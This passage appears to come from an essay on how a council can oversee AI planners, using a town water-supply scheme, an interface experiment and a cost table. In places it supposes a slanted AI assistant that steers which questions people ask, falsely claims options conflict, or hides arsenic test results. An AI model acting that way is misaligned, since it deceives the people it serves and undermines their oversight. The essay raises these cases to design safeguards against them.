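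| | Chatbot | Template interface |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who found a best plan | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores could easily be due to chance. People with the chatbot asked half as many questions, although one of their questions could trigger several queries to the planning program. They also found its explanations more helpful. A council that finds a chatbot's explanations helpful should not assume that the conversation has led it to a better plan.

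In the town example, a councillor could ask whether £40 million would cover the mains repair and a few small wells, a combination no planner had proposed. Questions like this reduce the planner's control over which options the council considers and let the council express more of its preferences than it could in a single vote.

The planner could still influence which questions people ask. In the experiment, the chatbot had suggested 61.7% of the questions people asked it. A slanted assistant could keep suggesting comparisons between the wells and the pipeline and never suggest asking about costs after the tenth year. It could also claim that two options conflict when they do not. The persuaders in MindGames could not do this because they were limited to true facts. A separate program should check for conflicts, as one did in this experiment. Fouilhé and colleagues used an honest system, laypeople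 and a single task, so they did not test how well exploration resists manipulation.

### The rules applied to three plans

Suppose the council requires a template with fixed units and a column for the option of doing nothing. The council expects the wells to overrun by 20% and the other two schemes by 10%, based on past projects.

| | Wells | Pipeline | Mains repair | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
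| Planner's construction estimate | £25m | £38m | £22m | £0 |
| Construction cost based on past projects | £30m | £42m | £24m | £0 |
| Additional costs over 30 years | £12m | £9m | £0 | £0 |
| Summers out of 20 with enough water | 19 | 20 | 17 | 12 |
| Summers out of 20 with a shortage | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The pipeline no longer fits the £40 million budget, which leaves the wells and the mains repair. Over 30 years, the wells would prevent three more shortages than the mains repair. On construction costs alone, the wells cost £6 million more, or £2 million for each additional shortage prevented. With the additional costs included, they cost £18 million more, or £6 million per shortage. The council might well choose the wells at £2 million per shortage and the mains repair at £6 million.

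The decision may therefore depend on one row, and the council has to think of that row before it knows about the arsenic. It could ask rival planners and critics to suggest rows, and add a final line for any other fact that might change the decision. A planner that had the arsenic results but left this line blank would be making a false statement instead of just omitting a true one. The planner would then be easier to penalise, but only if somebody found out that it had the results.

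The columns are just as important. If no planner proposes repairing the mains, someone other than the wells planner must. Council staff could write that alternative, or the council could pay another AI planner to find the cheapest adequate scheme. Someone also has to decide when there are enough alternatives, because the best one may be missing even from a long list.

A template also leaves out useful information that does not fit its rows. The figure of nineteen good summers for the wells may be based on decades of records or on three weeks of pumping, but the table shows the same number either way. It has no place for a plan to repair the mains first, measure the supply for two summers, and drill only if the town still needs more water. That might be the best plan, but it would take a few paragraphs to explain. The council could allow 200 words of free text for each plan and let a rival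 reply at the same length. This would restore some useful explanation but also give both planners room to persuade.
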